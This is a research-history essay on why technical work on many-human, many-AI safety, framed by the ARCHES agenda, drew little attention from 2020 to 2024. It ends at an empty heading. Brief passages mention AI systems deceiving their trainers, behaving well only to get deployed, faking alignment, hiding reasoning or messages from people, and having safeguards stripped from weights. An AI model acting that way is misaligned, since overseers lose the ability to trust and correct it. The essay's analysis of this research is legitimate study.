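# Why safety research on many humans and many AI systems drew little technical work, 2020 to 2024

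## Many-human, many-AI safety and the explanations for its neglect

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Much of the technical work deals with alignment, which means getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. Researchers usually study one party giving instructions to one system. In 2020, Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley and David Krueger of Mila at the Université de Montréal argued that researchers must also prepare for many people handing tasks to many AI systems at once. Their report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), lists 29 research directions.

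Technical work on the many-human, many-AI case was still scarce at the end of 2024. One possible explanation is that researchers had no benchmarks. Others are that funders and AI companies were paying for other work, that language models took up researchers' attention, that the problems belong to economists and political scientists, and that researchers decided to solve the easier case first.

The "existential safety" of the title means preventing human extinction through AI. Critch and Krueger focused on extinction rather than catastrophe in general because it is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. In a follow-up post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch widened the term to cover harms of comparable moral weight, which is the sense relevant here. He also insisted that alignment and existential safety are different objectives.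 He said that about half his motivation for the post was the worry that progress on alignment would not be enough for existential safety.

### Four cases of delegation

Critch and Krueger organise their report around "delegation" instead of "alignment". Delegation means that humans hand responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. They made the change because the meaning of alignment is unclear once there are several people or several systems. If five people own a system and disagree, it is unclear with whom the system should be aligned. If there are five systems, alignment could mean that each one suits its own owner or that the whole collection suits everybody.

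ARCHES (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies delegation by the number of human stakeholders, listed first, and the number of AI systems, listed second. A stakeholder is a person, or an institution unified enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. According to the paper, when an institution qualifies is an open research question. AI systems count as separate when they run on separate hardware or virtual machines, with high bandwidth within each unit and relatively low bandwidth between units.

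Suppose Ana owns a furniture workshop and uses an AI assistant to buy timber. This is single/single delegation. Ana needs to understand what the assistant will do, tell it what she wants, and stop it if it goes wrong. Critch and Krueger call these abilities comprehension, instruction and control. An assistant that buys oak when she wanted ash is an ordinary alignment failure. Twelve of the 29 research directions concern single/single delegation, among them preference learning, which trains a system on human judgements of which outputs or behaviours are better.

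Now Ana adds an assistant for deliveries and another for cash. She is still the only stakeholder, so this is single/multi delegation, which has eight research directions. Each assistant may work well alone, but switching them off is now harder. If she stops the cash assistant while the buying assistant keeps ordering, she may be worse off than if she had left both running. Critch and Krueger make the same point with hospitals: one doctor can safely take a sick day, but not all of them on the same day.

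Ana's case becomes multi/single delegation when she takes on two partners and the three run one assistant as a committee. One partner hates debt and another wants to expand. Someone has to decide how the assistant should weigh their wishes, and whether any one partner can halt a purchase or all three must agree. The partners may also want to discuss replacing the assistant without it having access to the discussion. Five research directions deal with this case, which overlaps with social choice, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision.

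In multi/multi delegation, many people delegate tasks to many AI systems, as when rival workshops each buy an AI assistant and all the assistants bid for the same timber. Even if every assistant does exactly what its owner asked, the bidding can drive prices to absurd levels or strip the forest. In this example, each developer has tested its own assistant, but nobody has tested how the assistants behave together.

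Critch's later essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), follows a similar story to its end. Competing technology firms sell "management assistant" software. Companies that decline to automate fall behind, and the automated ones come to trade mostly with each other. Governments lose track of what these companies are doing, and eventually resources that humans need and machines do not, such as arable land and drinking water, run out. Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep pace. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives every version. He concludes that aligning or shutting down particular systems might not be enough.

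The story is a scenario and doesn't prove what will happen. A sceptic can also point out that the companies in it pursue opaque objectives at odds with human well-being, so better single/single alignment would have helped. Critch, too, sees a role for work on individual systems, which he calls complementary to interventions on the competitive structure. The disagreement is over how much danger remains once the individual systems are aligned.

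The number of research directions falls from twelve to eight to five to four as the cases move from one human and one AI system to many of each. For control in the single/multi case, Critch and Krueger describe problems but offer no actionable direction, and leave readers to find one. So even the people calling for research on many humans and many AI systems had less to suggest for it.

### The multiplicity thesis

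Alignment for one person and one system was far from solved in 2020, which makes it reasonable to ask why anyone should have worried about the harder cases. Critch and Krueger answer with what they call the multiplicity thesis. Soon after people work out how one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will probably exist for others to seek a share in controlling it, or for its creators or other institutions to replicate what it can do. They list four pathways:

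1. Outside stakeholders see how much the system could do and try to own it or share control of it.
2. The creators fall out over how to use it. They may never have discussed the matter, especially if they doubted that the system would work.
3. The creators make money by selling copies.
4. Other research groups see what the system can do and build their own.

More people become involved when outsiders take an interest in an AI system or its creators disagree, and more systems appear as its maker sells it and competitors imitate it. Within a year, a partner could buy into Ana's workshop, the partners could argue about debt, the assistant's maker could sell it to the workshop down the road, and a competitor could bring out a cheaper version.

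The thesis is a fairly modest claim about incentives. Critch and Krueger go further when they recommend that researchers start on multi/multi problems early. They first set out an optimistic view, on which people coordinate without special technical tools. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage, and internet engineers have long governed shared protocols with no formal hierarchy. For the pessimistic view, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they trace to trading algorithms run by competing parties, and the First World War, in which weapons had advanced faster than the generals' ideas about how to use them. They do not claim to know which view is right, and they openly base their recommendation on a value judgement that it is wise to think about multi/multi problems in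 technical detail before society needs the solutions.

This matters for explaining the neglect because a researcher who fully accepted the multiplicity thesis and shared the optimistic view of human coordination could, without contradicting themselves, never write a multi/multi paper.

Critch and Krueger make a sharper argument, based on the difference between research benefits and deployment benefits. Single/single research helps later research on the harder cases. But if it produces a breakthrough and several companies release reliable assistants for their own customers, the result is a multi/multi situation that none of the companies designed for. If Ana's assistant had stayed unreliable, the other workshops would not have bought one. On this argument, solving the single/single case first shortens the time left for the other cases. How worrying that is depends on whether society can learn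 from the resulting mistakes, which they say it usually can unless a mistake kills everyone.

### The four multi/multi directions, and what counts as work on them

Directions 26 to 29 cover the multi/multi case. One of them uses the term "prepotent", which Critch and Krueger coined. AI is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try.

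Research on capacity oversight criteria (direction 26) would identify which resources, such as computing power or data, are necessary or sufficient for a group to build prepotent AI. Regulators could then require developers whose resources exceed a threshold to register or be audited, much as some American farm rules apply only above a certain level of production or fuel storage.

Social contract learning (27) would teach AI systems to respect the unwritten terms on which people and institutions live together, as well as the user's wishes. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with self-driving cars. A car has to protect its passenger well enough to keep the customer, respect other vehicles, and avoid joining thousands of similar cars in a traffic jam.

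Reimplementation security (28) would prevent one stakeholder from modifying or rebuilding an AI system in a way that endangers the wider interaction. If the timber market depends on every assistant obeying a spending limit, a workshop should not be able to remove the limit from its own copy. One suggested tool is scrambling a program so that outsiders can use it without understanding how it works.

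Human-compatible equilibria (29) are stable arrangements in which nobody has much incentive to replace a person with software. The report illustrates the opposite with a business owner who outsources her blog to a search-optimisation firm, first the layout, then the headlines, and finally all the posts. The proposed mathematics comes from game theory, where researchers already study players who submit computer programs to play on their behalf.

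These four directions share a heading but differ considerably. Direction 28 is close to computer security, while direction 29 calls for game theory and models of human thinking. One explanation may therefore fit some of them and fail for others. For example, a lack of benchmarks is a poor explanation for the neglect of direction 29, since a theorist can begin with a two-player game and a proof, but it is a much better one for direction 26. For that direction, Critch and Krueger ask how anyone could learn what it takes to build prepotent systems without building some, and they propose starting with small experiments on how computing resources translate into winning games.

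Technical work here means theorems, algorithms, experiments, datasets and evaluations, not policy analysis or essays. For example, an experiment measuring how much extra computing power lets one learning system dominate another would count, as a contribution to direction 26, but a proposal that governments license large AI projects would not. ARCHES is a research agenda, so it does not count, and neither do Critch's two later pieces. This definition fits Critch's use of "neglect", which compares an area's technical progress with the progress he thinks it needs, regardless of how much "buzz" surrounds it.

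Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which researchers train several AI agents by trial and reward in a shared environment, is harder to classify. It is technical work on many AI systems, but it often has no human stakeholders, and Critch files it under "zero/multi". He scored ten research areas for neglect, with 10 as the worst. For 2020 he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 4, preference learning 1, and computational social choice, which designs and analyses methods of group decision, 5. Accountability in machine learning, the only area he classed as multi/multi, got 7. He calls the scores entirely subjective, but they show how much depends on the definition. A count of every paper with several artificial agents will show a busy field, which shrinks if the papers must also involve several human stakeholders.

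Researchers' motives don't help determine which work counts as many-human, many-AI safety research, because Critch and Krueger expected people to pursue many of their directions for reasons unrelated to existential safety. For example, a traffic engineer could advance direction 27 without having heard of ARCHES.

### Five explanations

Each of the five explanations leads one to expect different things in the record.

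| Explanation | Claim | What one should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Researchers had no benchmarks or model systems to experiment on. | Papers cluster around the few test environments that exist, and more papers follow when a new one appears. Theory suffers less than experiment. | Suitable environments existed and safety researchers left them unused, or theorems were as scarce as experiments. |
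| Funding and company | Funders and AI companies concentrated on aligning single models. | Grants and company teams go mostly to single/single work. Where money for multi/multi work does appear, papers follow. | Funders offered money and few people applied, or researchers who needed neither funders nor companies stayed away too. |
| Language-model | The rise of language models after 2020 drew safety work towards per-model evaluation, meaning safety tests of one AI model at a time. | Multi/multi work holds steady or grows until the turn to language models, then stalls. The same people change topic. | The work was just as scarce before the turn, or grew faster after it. |
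| Discipline | The problems belong more to economics and political science than to machine learning. | Social scientists publish on these questions while machine-learning researchers mostly do not. Other safety problems close to economics fare equally badly. | A problem just as close to economics drew plenty of machine-learning work. |
| Priority | Researchers knew of the problems and chose to solve the single/single case first. | Researchers give this reason in print or in surveys, ideally before anyone asks them to account for the gap. | Researchers had not heard of the problems, or ranked them high and worked on something else anyway. |

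Several of these ideas were around from the start. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, interviewed Critch about ARCHES on its podcast. According to the show notes, he thought existential risk was most likely to come from the side effects of many AI systems and stakeholders competing where industry's incentives do not naturally cover safety. That is half of the funding and company explanation. The other half is that technology companies can't ship products without robust systems, meaning systems that can cope with conditions unlike those of their training, so Critch thought robustness was never likely to be neglected. Similarly, Ana's supplier loses a customer if the assistant buys the wrong wood, but loses nothing obvious if the whole timber market becomes unstable.

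Critch's own vocabulary supports the discipline explanation. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes avoiding dangerous competitive processes as a task for mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested behaviour produces a good result. It also borrows a concept from sociology. As for priority, Critch acknowledged that many people working on alignment, himself included, thought of it as a stepping stone to the larger problem.

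Critch and Krueger gave reasons for a different gap, the absence of existential risk from technical research agendas. They wrote, for example, that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harms their work might do, and that science fiction had made the subject embarrassing for some academics. These reasons may well be correct, but they apply to single/single research into existential risk about as much as to multi/multi research, so they cannot explain much of the difference between the two.

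### Why the test is hard

There is only one episode to study, and nobody can rerun 2020 to 2024 with a good set of multi/multi benchmarks, or with the same researchers and no language models. Earlier years and neighbouring problems offer comparisons that partly substitute for a rerun, but they differ from this case in more than one way.

The explanations also do not exclude each other, and some of them probably reinforce each other. Funders ask researchers what matters, and students learn the skills that companies hire for. Language models are easy to test alone, so their arrival changed both what researchers could measure and what they found interesting. More than one of these causes might have been enough by itself. If a funder had announced a large programme for multi/multi research in 2022 and few people had applied, this would have counted against a simple version of the funding explanation.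 It would not have shown that money was irrelevant, because a shortage of benchmarks alone could have kept people away.

The shortage of benchmarks and funding may also be a result of the neglect rather than its cause. Researchers build benchmarks, so a subject with few researchers will have few benchmarks. Funders cannot support proposals that nobody writes, so an empty grant record is equally consistent with uninterested funders and with a lack of applicants. Dates help a little in telling cause from effect. If papers follow within a year or two of a new test environment, that supports the measurement explanation. If the papers come first and the environment grows out of them, the shortage of environments looks more like a result of the neglect.

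No single kind of evidence settles why the area was neglected, either. Publication counts show how little work was done, but not why. Grant records show what funders chose, but seldom what they turned down. Researchers' statements come closest to giving reasons, but those reasons may be justifications for what the researchers were already doing.

The shortage also predates ARCHES. Critch and Krueger reviewed five technical agendas from 2014 to 2018 and found that four did not directly address AI systems serving multiple stakeholders. The fifth, by Stuart Russell and colleagues in 2015, had a section on law and ethics that could be read as doing so. An explanation therefore has to cover both why so little work existed in 2020 and why so little followed a public invitation to do more. A turn to language models after 2020 could help explain only the second.

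It is unclear how much work anyone should have expected by the end of 2024. Critch, the lead author of ARCHES, gave forecasts alongside his scores. He thought that neglect of accountability in machine learning would fall from 7 to 5 by 2030, and neglect of computational social choice from 5 to 4. He therefore expected a decade of slow progress in the areas he considered most socially complex.

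## How much technical work was published from 2020 to 2024

In November 2020, five months after ARCHES, Critch gave ten research areas neglect scores out of 10 for 2015 and 2020, and forecast their scores for 2030. The scores measure a lack of technical progress, not of publicity. He also scored how much new contributions to each area would help existential safety. Five of the ten areas are relevant to the case of many humans and many AI systems or offer a useful comparison with it.

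| Research area | Humans/AI systems | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

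Accountability research tries to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what machine-learning systems do. Critch thought no area on his list was more helpful, yet its neglect score had fallen by only one point in five years. He said there was very little technical work at its core, and he gave it 3 out of 10 for educational value because there was so little developed work to learn from.

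Preference learning's neglect score fell from 5 to 1 in the same five years, but Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers well enough to sell them products and advertisements. Interpretability, which tries to make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people, was still neglected in 2020, though he expected companies to fix that because they would need it to develop products faster. He also expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to keep growing, since agents that learn against each other keep creating new challenges to learn from, but he doubted that the field would become more "civic-minded" as it grew.

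These scores are a poor measure of how many papers existed. Critch gave human-robot interaction a 4 for 2020, but explained that he would have given it a 3 if he were judging the size of the field. He raised the score because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it. He also wrote with "essentially zero deference" to other researchers' judgement, and he had some reason to stress how much remained to do because he was recommending these areas to students.

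Critch's choice of areas may be a better guide to volume than his scores. He included only topics on which groups of researchers were already writing up results. Four of the ten concern one person and one AI system, two concern many people and one system, and one concerns many of each. Three involve no human stakeholder, and none concerns one person with many systems. Another author could have divided the field differently, but Critch was looking for socially complex research and found only one established area involving many people and many systems. He also pointed to a 2018 paper by Thomas Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations, which had eight citations, and saw little else about the robustness of whole institutions or societies.

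### The cooperation agendas of 2019 to 2021

Research agendas were much easier to find than results. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field devoted to helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. Researchers at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Waterloo began drafting it in August 2019, before ARCHES came out. They prepared the December 2020 version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

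Cooperative AI researchers distinguish "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination problems. Alignment research deals with vertical problems, in which one party, the principal, has wishes that take priority, as when Ana, who runs a workshop, tells her assistant to buy ash instead of oak. A horizontal problem has several principals whose preferences all count, as when Ana's workshop and its rivals need the same forest to survive. Cooperative AI concentrates on horizontal problems and takes each party's preferences as given, leaving others to work on aligning each assistant.

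Some of these problems are multi/multi, though they are not called that. Dafoe and colleagues expect teams of a person and an AI system to deal with other such teams, with more and more of the cooperation happening directly between the AI systems. Their main everyday example is traffic. A car needs to cross several busy lanes, and another car will make room only if it can rely on the first to keep moving and not stay in the lane it was let into. Each car has a passenger, so the example involves two human stakeholders and two AI systems.

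However, a researcher can turn the same problem into an experiment with two programs that earn points for getting across a grid. The experiment then has no passengers, and its result belongs with what Critch calls zero/multi. This can happen with much of the agenda. Dafoe and colleagues divide cooperative ability into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Researchers can study the first three using two programs and no people. People are harder to remove from the work on institutions. For example, Dafoe and colleagues ask what congestion charge would maximise human welfare, and whether a navigation app could offer drivers a joint plan that leaves everyone better off and that nobody has a reason to abandon.

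Another agenda from this period is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The Center studies how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, which it calls s-risks. The agenda draws on machine learning, game theory, international relations and several other fields to find ways to avoid conflict between transformative AI systems, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

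Human stakeholders appear in this agenda too. Center on Long-Term Risk worries about strategic threats from "AI-assisted humans" as well as from AI agents, and one part of the agenda covers systems with a person in the loop. An example about two countries shows the sort of theory it has in mind. The countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each of them. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost each side *c*. Their expected payoffs from war are:

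- first country: *pd* − *c*
- second country: (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*

If both countries trust a computer simulation that gives the first country the same probability of winning, and they let one run decide who gets the territory, the expected payoffs become *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each side saves *c*. With a territory worth 100, a 60% chance of victory for the first country and a cost of 20 to each side, war is worth 40 and 20 to the two sides, while the simulation is worth 60 and 40. The arrangement works only if both countries trust the simulator and the loser honours the result.

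The example is hard to classify in a count of papers because the same algebra fits two readings. The players can be countries, which makes this a problem about human institutions that delegate a decision to software, or they can be two programs, with no human stakeholders. The classification therefore depends on a sentence or two of interpretation.

The groups behind these agendas knew of each other's work. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's work on multi agent systems* gives ARCHES and Cooperative AI as examples of similar research with motives other than preventing s-risks. In a footnote, Dafoe and colleagues cite ARCHES as an agenda from the AI safety community that partly emphasises cooperation. The footnote also mentions a November 2020 paper on AI and cooperation, mostly between humans and machines, for the Computing Community Consortium, an American group that promotes computing research.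 Critch and Krueger thank Allan Dafoe for comments on their draft. Because of these connections, the citations of ARCHES are weak evidence that it was reaching new people. By the end of 2020, a researcher who wanted a problem of this kind could choose from several published lists.

### Directions 26 to 29, counted narrowly and broadly

Whether anyone took up the multi/multi (many-human, many-AI) research directions in ARCHES depends on which work is counted. A narrow count includes technical work that cites ARCHES for its multi/multi problems or adopts its multi/multi framing. A broad count also includes technical work on the same problem under another name.

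A citation search alone would get the narrow count wrong, because Critch's vocabulary could spread without anyone doing the technical work he wanted. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines AI existential safety in exactly Critch's words, but the chapter is a history and presents much of the field's development as an effort to understand alignment.

#### Capacity oversight criteria (26)

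Critch and Krueger want research that would help society sort computing projects into those that are obviously safe, those that need the developer's own precautions, those that need outside oversight, and those that nobody should attempt. Compute thresholds, which trigger duties for developers who use more than a set amount of computing power, clearly address this problem. The United States and the European Union had both written such thresholds into rules for AI developers by the end of 2024. A legal threshold is policy, though, and the technical contribution would be evidence about how much capability a given amount of computing produces and how quickly better algorithms make a threshold obsolete. Critch and Krueger also anticipated that developers would stay just below a threshold.

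Dangerous-capability tests fit direction 26 less well. They measure what a finished model can do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack, whereas direction 26 is about what a group needs to build a dangerous system. The tests would qualify if researchers used them to relate capabilities to the computing power, data or staff behind each model. Direction 26 is also meant to let outsiders assess systems they don't own, so a company that tests its own model and keeps the scores private has only done a per-model evaluation.

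Accountability research overlaps with safety research on many humans and many AI systems. Critch compared AI companies with pharmaceutical companies, which need certification before they can develop a synthetic virus and must then accept outside audits. European data-protection law had begun to govern how companies use data, but Critch thought society would also need accountability for private uses of computing, because DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength through computing power, without human examples.

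Other researchers approached the problem by studying power. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, covered many of the same topics in a later series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. Hendrycks and his co-author reported that they were working on ways to estimate a model's power and to limit or penalise it. They wrote that "just a handful" of people worked in that area. Their work is close to direction 26, in which Critch and Krueger hope for a theory that predicts when one system will dominate another without testing them against each other.

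#### Social contract learning (27)

Critch and Krueger illustrate direction 27 with two employees of different companies, Alice and Bob, who go on a date. Alice offers to have her company buy widgets from his at an absurdly high price. Bob's shareholders would profit, but he declines because he thinks she should represent her own employer properly. An assistant that had learned only what Bob's company wants would take the deal.

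Work on norm learning can reasonably be counted under direction 27 if the system learns norms that several parties share and follows them even when its own user would gain by breaking them. A system that learns one user's idea of good manners is doing preference learning.

Research on norms long predates ARCHES. Dafoe and colleagues report that multi-agent research had expanded over the previous two decades to cover norms, institutions and joint decision-making. They also discuss self-driving cars, which Critch and Krueger recommend as a starting point. Cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles had trouble with assertive human drivers, who might claim the right of way by inching forward at a junction. A solution to that problem would count towards direction 27. Most work applying social choice to language models belongs under multi/single delegation, because it usually involves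 many people and one model.

#### Reimplementation security (28)

A language model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of them can train the model further and may be able to remove its safeguards. Research on tamper-resistant weights, which aims to prevent this, fits direction 28 quite closely.

The narrow count differs from the broad one in the reason for preventing the change. Direction 28 is meant to protect the wider interaction, such as the timber market with its spending limits. An experiment with one model and one attacker can show that the safeguard holds, but to address the multi/multi problem directly, it would also have to show what happens to everyone else's assistants when the safeguard fails.

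The direction covers more than released models. Critch and Krueger want large companies to let many developers run experiments on a powerful system without any one of them being able to read all of its code. They also suggest using machine learning to detect intruders in cloud computing centres, and Hendrycks and his co-author list existing research on that subject. Security specialists have commercial and military reasons to work on these problems, so the broad count here would have grown even if nobody had read ARCHES.

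#### Human-compatible equilibria (29)

This is the most mathematical of the four directions. In a Nash equilibrium, a standard idea in game theory, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a computer program, and neither has a reason to replace hers after seeing the other's. Critch and Krueger extend this to people with three components:

- *H*, a human being
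- *P*, a program that models how the human makes decisions
- *Q*, an AI system

*P*, *Q* and *H* form a human-compatible equilibrium if *P* and *Q* are in a program equilibrium and *P*'s play against *Q* is an excellent prediction of how *H* would play against *Q*.

ARCHES proposes using a model of a human, taken from cognitive science, as one of the two programs in a program equilibrium. Suppose Ana bargains over timber with a supplier's pricing software. If a good model of Ana is in program equilibrium with the software, she has some assurance that she won't be replaced in the negotiation. The better the model, the more assurance she has. One technical obstacle is that a program trying to predict Ana's model may have to simulate the model simulating the program, and so on until the computer runs out of memory. Critch had already shown in 2019 that programs can avoid this regress and cooperate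 by looking for proofs about each other's behaviour.

A true successor would have to include that human model and examine whether the person keeps her role. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024), an economics paper, comes fairly close. In its framework, each user has an AI agent and can consult it before acting in a game. The user and the agent may have different information and different goals for their conversation, and the resulting equilibria can differ in kind from those without AI. This setting has many people and many AI systems, but the person still makes the final move, whereas direction 29 concerns whether she would continue to make it.

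| Direction | Work that enters the narrow count | Work that enters the broad count | What the broad work may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26. Capacity oversight criteria | Experiments or theory on the resources that let a group build prepotent AI, meant for outside oversight | Technical studies behind compute thresholds; capability tests tied to resources; estimates of a model's power | Oversight by people other than the developer |
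| 27. Social contract learning | Systems that learn terms shared by several people and institutions | Norm learning among several agents; self-driving cars that cope with human drivers | Human stakeholders with different interests |
| 28. Reimplementation security | Protection against changes that endanger a many-party interaction | Tamper-resistant weights; program obfuscation; intrusion detection | The effect of a modified system on everyone else |
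| 29. Human-compatible equilibria | Program equilibria in which one player is a model of a human | Games in which every user has an AI agent, as in Immorlica and colleagues | The possibility that software replaces the human |

Turning these boundaries into totals would require checking every paper that cites ARCHES and reading the security, governance and game-theory papers that do not. Without that search, a zero in the narrow count would be a guess. The boundaries do show how much the answer can vary. Directions 26 and 28 are closely related to computer security and AI regulation, two fields with many reasons to grow. Direction 29 has a long tradition of game theory behind it, but its distinctive question is so specific that most work on AI and games will not address it.

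### Counts of the whole field

Dafoe and colleagues attempted a systematic count, though of citations rather than papers. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems by whether the agents' interests coincided, conflicted or were mixed, then looked at which of these papers other researchers cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers.

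Purely conflicting interests are unusual. If two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority of them the players share at least some interests. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that researchers favoured games of pure conflict because the two-player version is mathematically convenient, since a computer can efficiently find a strategy with a guaranteed worst case.

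The method is rough, as they acknowledge, and most of the machine-learning citations still went to papers that the keywords did not mark as pure conflict. It also covers only the years before ARCHES. But it suggests that the moderate neglect score for multi-agent reinforcement learning makes the field look less neglected than it was. Some of the activity behind that score concerned games like Go and poker, in which two opponents have nothing to gain from cooperating.

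For alignment research in particular, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises a data-driven survey by Kirchner and colleagues, who found five clusters in the literature. Four of them are:

- agent alignment, which deals with systems trained to carry out complex actions
- foundational work, which includes formal theories of agency and decision-making
- tool alignment, which includes language models and interpretability
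- value alignment, which aims to understand human preferences and stop AI systems from acting against them

None of these four categories depends on how many people or AI systems are involved. A paper on Ana and her rivals could count as agent alignment if it trained the bidding assistants, as foundational work if it proved a theorem about them, or as value alignment if it focused on what the owners wanted. The absence of a multi/multi cluster could therefore mean that few such papers exist, or that a modest number exist but are spread across the other clusters.

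The count also depends on which literature is searched. A survey of alignment papers starts from what alignment researchers recognise as their subject, and Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES partly because they thought that subject too narrow. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) draws on a wider literature, with references ranging from AI safety via debate to aviation, hospital care and the use of deep learning in safety-critical perception. A wider search can find work by engineers who would never describe it as alignment, but it will still miss a paper on auctions or traffic that doesn't use the word "safety".

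Head counts would avoid some of these problems, but the available figures are closer to impressions. Hendrycks and his co-author gave cooperative AI their highest rating for importance and neglect but their lowest for tractability, and wrote that few researchers worked on it. One of their reasons for the research concerned the multi/multi case, where superintelligent systems, each fully aligned with one owner, could still drag their owners into "game-theoretic tragedies". Critch made a more specific estimate about agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they decide. He thought about half of the world's progress came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had only a small staff for it. Agent foundations involves no human stakeholders in his classification, so the estimate mainly shows how small a recognised safety field could be in 2020.

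Critch thought alignment research was generally unhelpful to existential safety, whereas Hendrycks and his co-author gave several kinds of it their highest rating for importance. Because they disagreed about this, it is more telling that both found little work on interactions among many parties. Their findings support the claim that dedicated work was scarce in 2020 and the first years afterwards. They are much weaker evidence about 2024, and they do not cover people in other fields who were solving the same problems for their own reasons.

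In a comment on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader accepted that past work in ordinary AI and machine learning had probably contributed a good deal to alignment. But the reader expected undirected research to become less and less efficient, because alignment probably needs people who are focused on it. If the same is true of multi/multi problems, a thousand papers on traffic and auctions may contribute less than one would expect from their number. Critch saw a similar pattern in research on fairness in machine learning. He gave the field as a whole a neglect score of only 3 because it was active, but he considered research on fairness for the sake of society-wide safety "quite neglected".

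A count can also go wrong if it treats all work on many agents as work on many people with many agents. Suppose four researchers each write a paper about Ana's timber market. The first trains two programs to trade timber for points. The second studies how Ana can supervise three assistants. The third asks how Ana and her partners should instruct a single assistant when they disagree. The fourth studies rival workshops whose owners want different things and each have an assistant. Only the fourth paper is multi/multi. A search for "multi-agent" would probably return every paper except the third, and a search for "human preferences" every paper except the first. A search for both terms would still return the second paper along with the fourth.

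## What funders paid for and what AI companies studied

Each of the four papers on Ana's timber market would need funding, and none would fit a call for research on aligning one model with its designers. If the choices of funders and companies explain why so little technical work was done, most of the money between 2020 and 2024 went to that kind of alignment research, and work on many people and many AI systems appeared where somebody offered money for it.

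### Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies modern AI. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years, including people with no university or company behind them. Each proposal had to fit one of four directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks, including how they change as systems improve
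- better ways of using human feedback on tasks that people find too difficult or slow to judge
- interpretability
- truthful and honest AI

None of these is about several stakeholders or several AI systems. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal's background to the call described four ways training could fail. People may give inadequate feedback, or the system may deceive them. The system may keep its abilities in a new situation but pursue the wrong aim, or it may behave well in training only to get deployed. All four leave a single system with objectives its designers did not intend.

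Beckstead and Bergal worried about competition because economic and military incentives might push people to deploy systems with undesirable objectives if those systems were cheaper or easier to build. The research they wanted would make safe systems easier to build but would not change the competition itself. An applicant who wanted to study rival AI systems could have argued that the work would help people keep their influence over the future, a justification the call allowed. The project would still have had to fit one of the four directions, most plausibly measuring risks.

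Before the call opened, Open Philanthropy posted a draft on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and asked for comments. It was willing to change the structure but unlikely to add or remove research directions. The grantmaker had therefore largely settled the topics before anyone applied, so an absence of multi/multi awards in this round does not show that nobody wanted to do the work.

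Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients of awards from April 2022, totaling $14,459,002. Six worked on interpretability, seven on human feedback, seven on truthful and honest AI, and two on measuring and forecasting risks. The other two are listed separately. Open Philanthropy also published a total of $15,700,072, and Good Ventures' list of the same name gives $16,604,737. Both of those lists include Surya Ganguli of Stanford University, who is not on the $14.5 million list, so the totals probably differ because the recipients changed.

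Two of the 24 recipients later received grants for research on cooperation from a funder of multi-agent research. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, one of the pair working on measuring and forecasting risks, received his to measure cooperation among competing algorithms. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was in the group for truthful and honest AI, received his to run a contest on cooperation. One would expect this if researchers with broad interests write the proposals that funders invite, but two people are a small sample, and they might have worked on both subjects anyway.

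In 2025, after the period covered here, Open Philanthropy issued another call for technical safety research. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas, including bypassing a model's safeguards, removing dangerous knowledge, and models that only pretend to be aligned. At least one area touches on several systems. It concerns models that encode their reasoning so that people cannot follow it, either in the text they write while working on a problem or in messages to each other. This problem does not require a second stakeholder, since Ana could have it with two assistants of her own.

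The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, organised its 2025 round differently, letting applicants flag their proposals for a Freedom track and a Fairness track as well as the main one (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*). Those names leave more room for questions about several stakeholders, but they are weak evidence about the projects on each track.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

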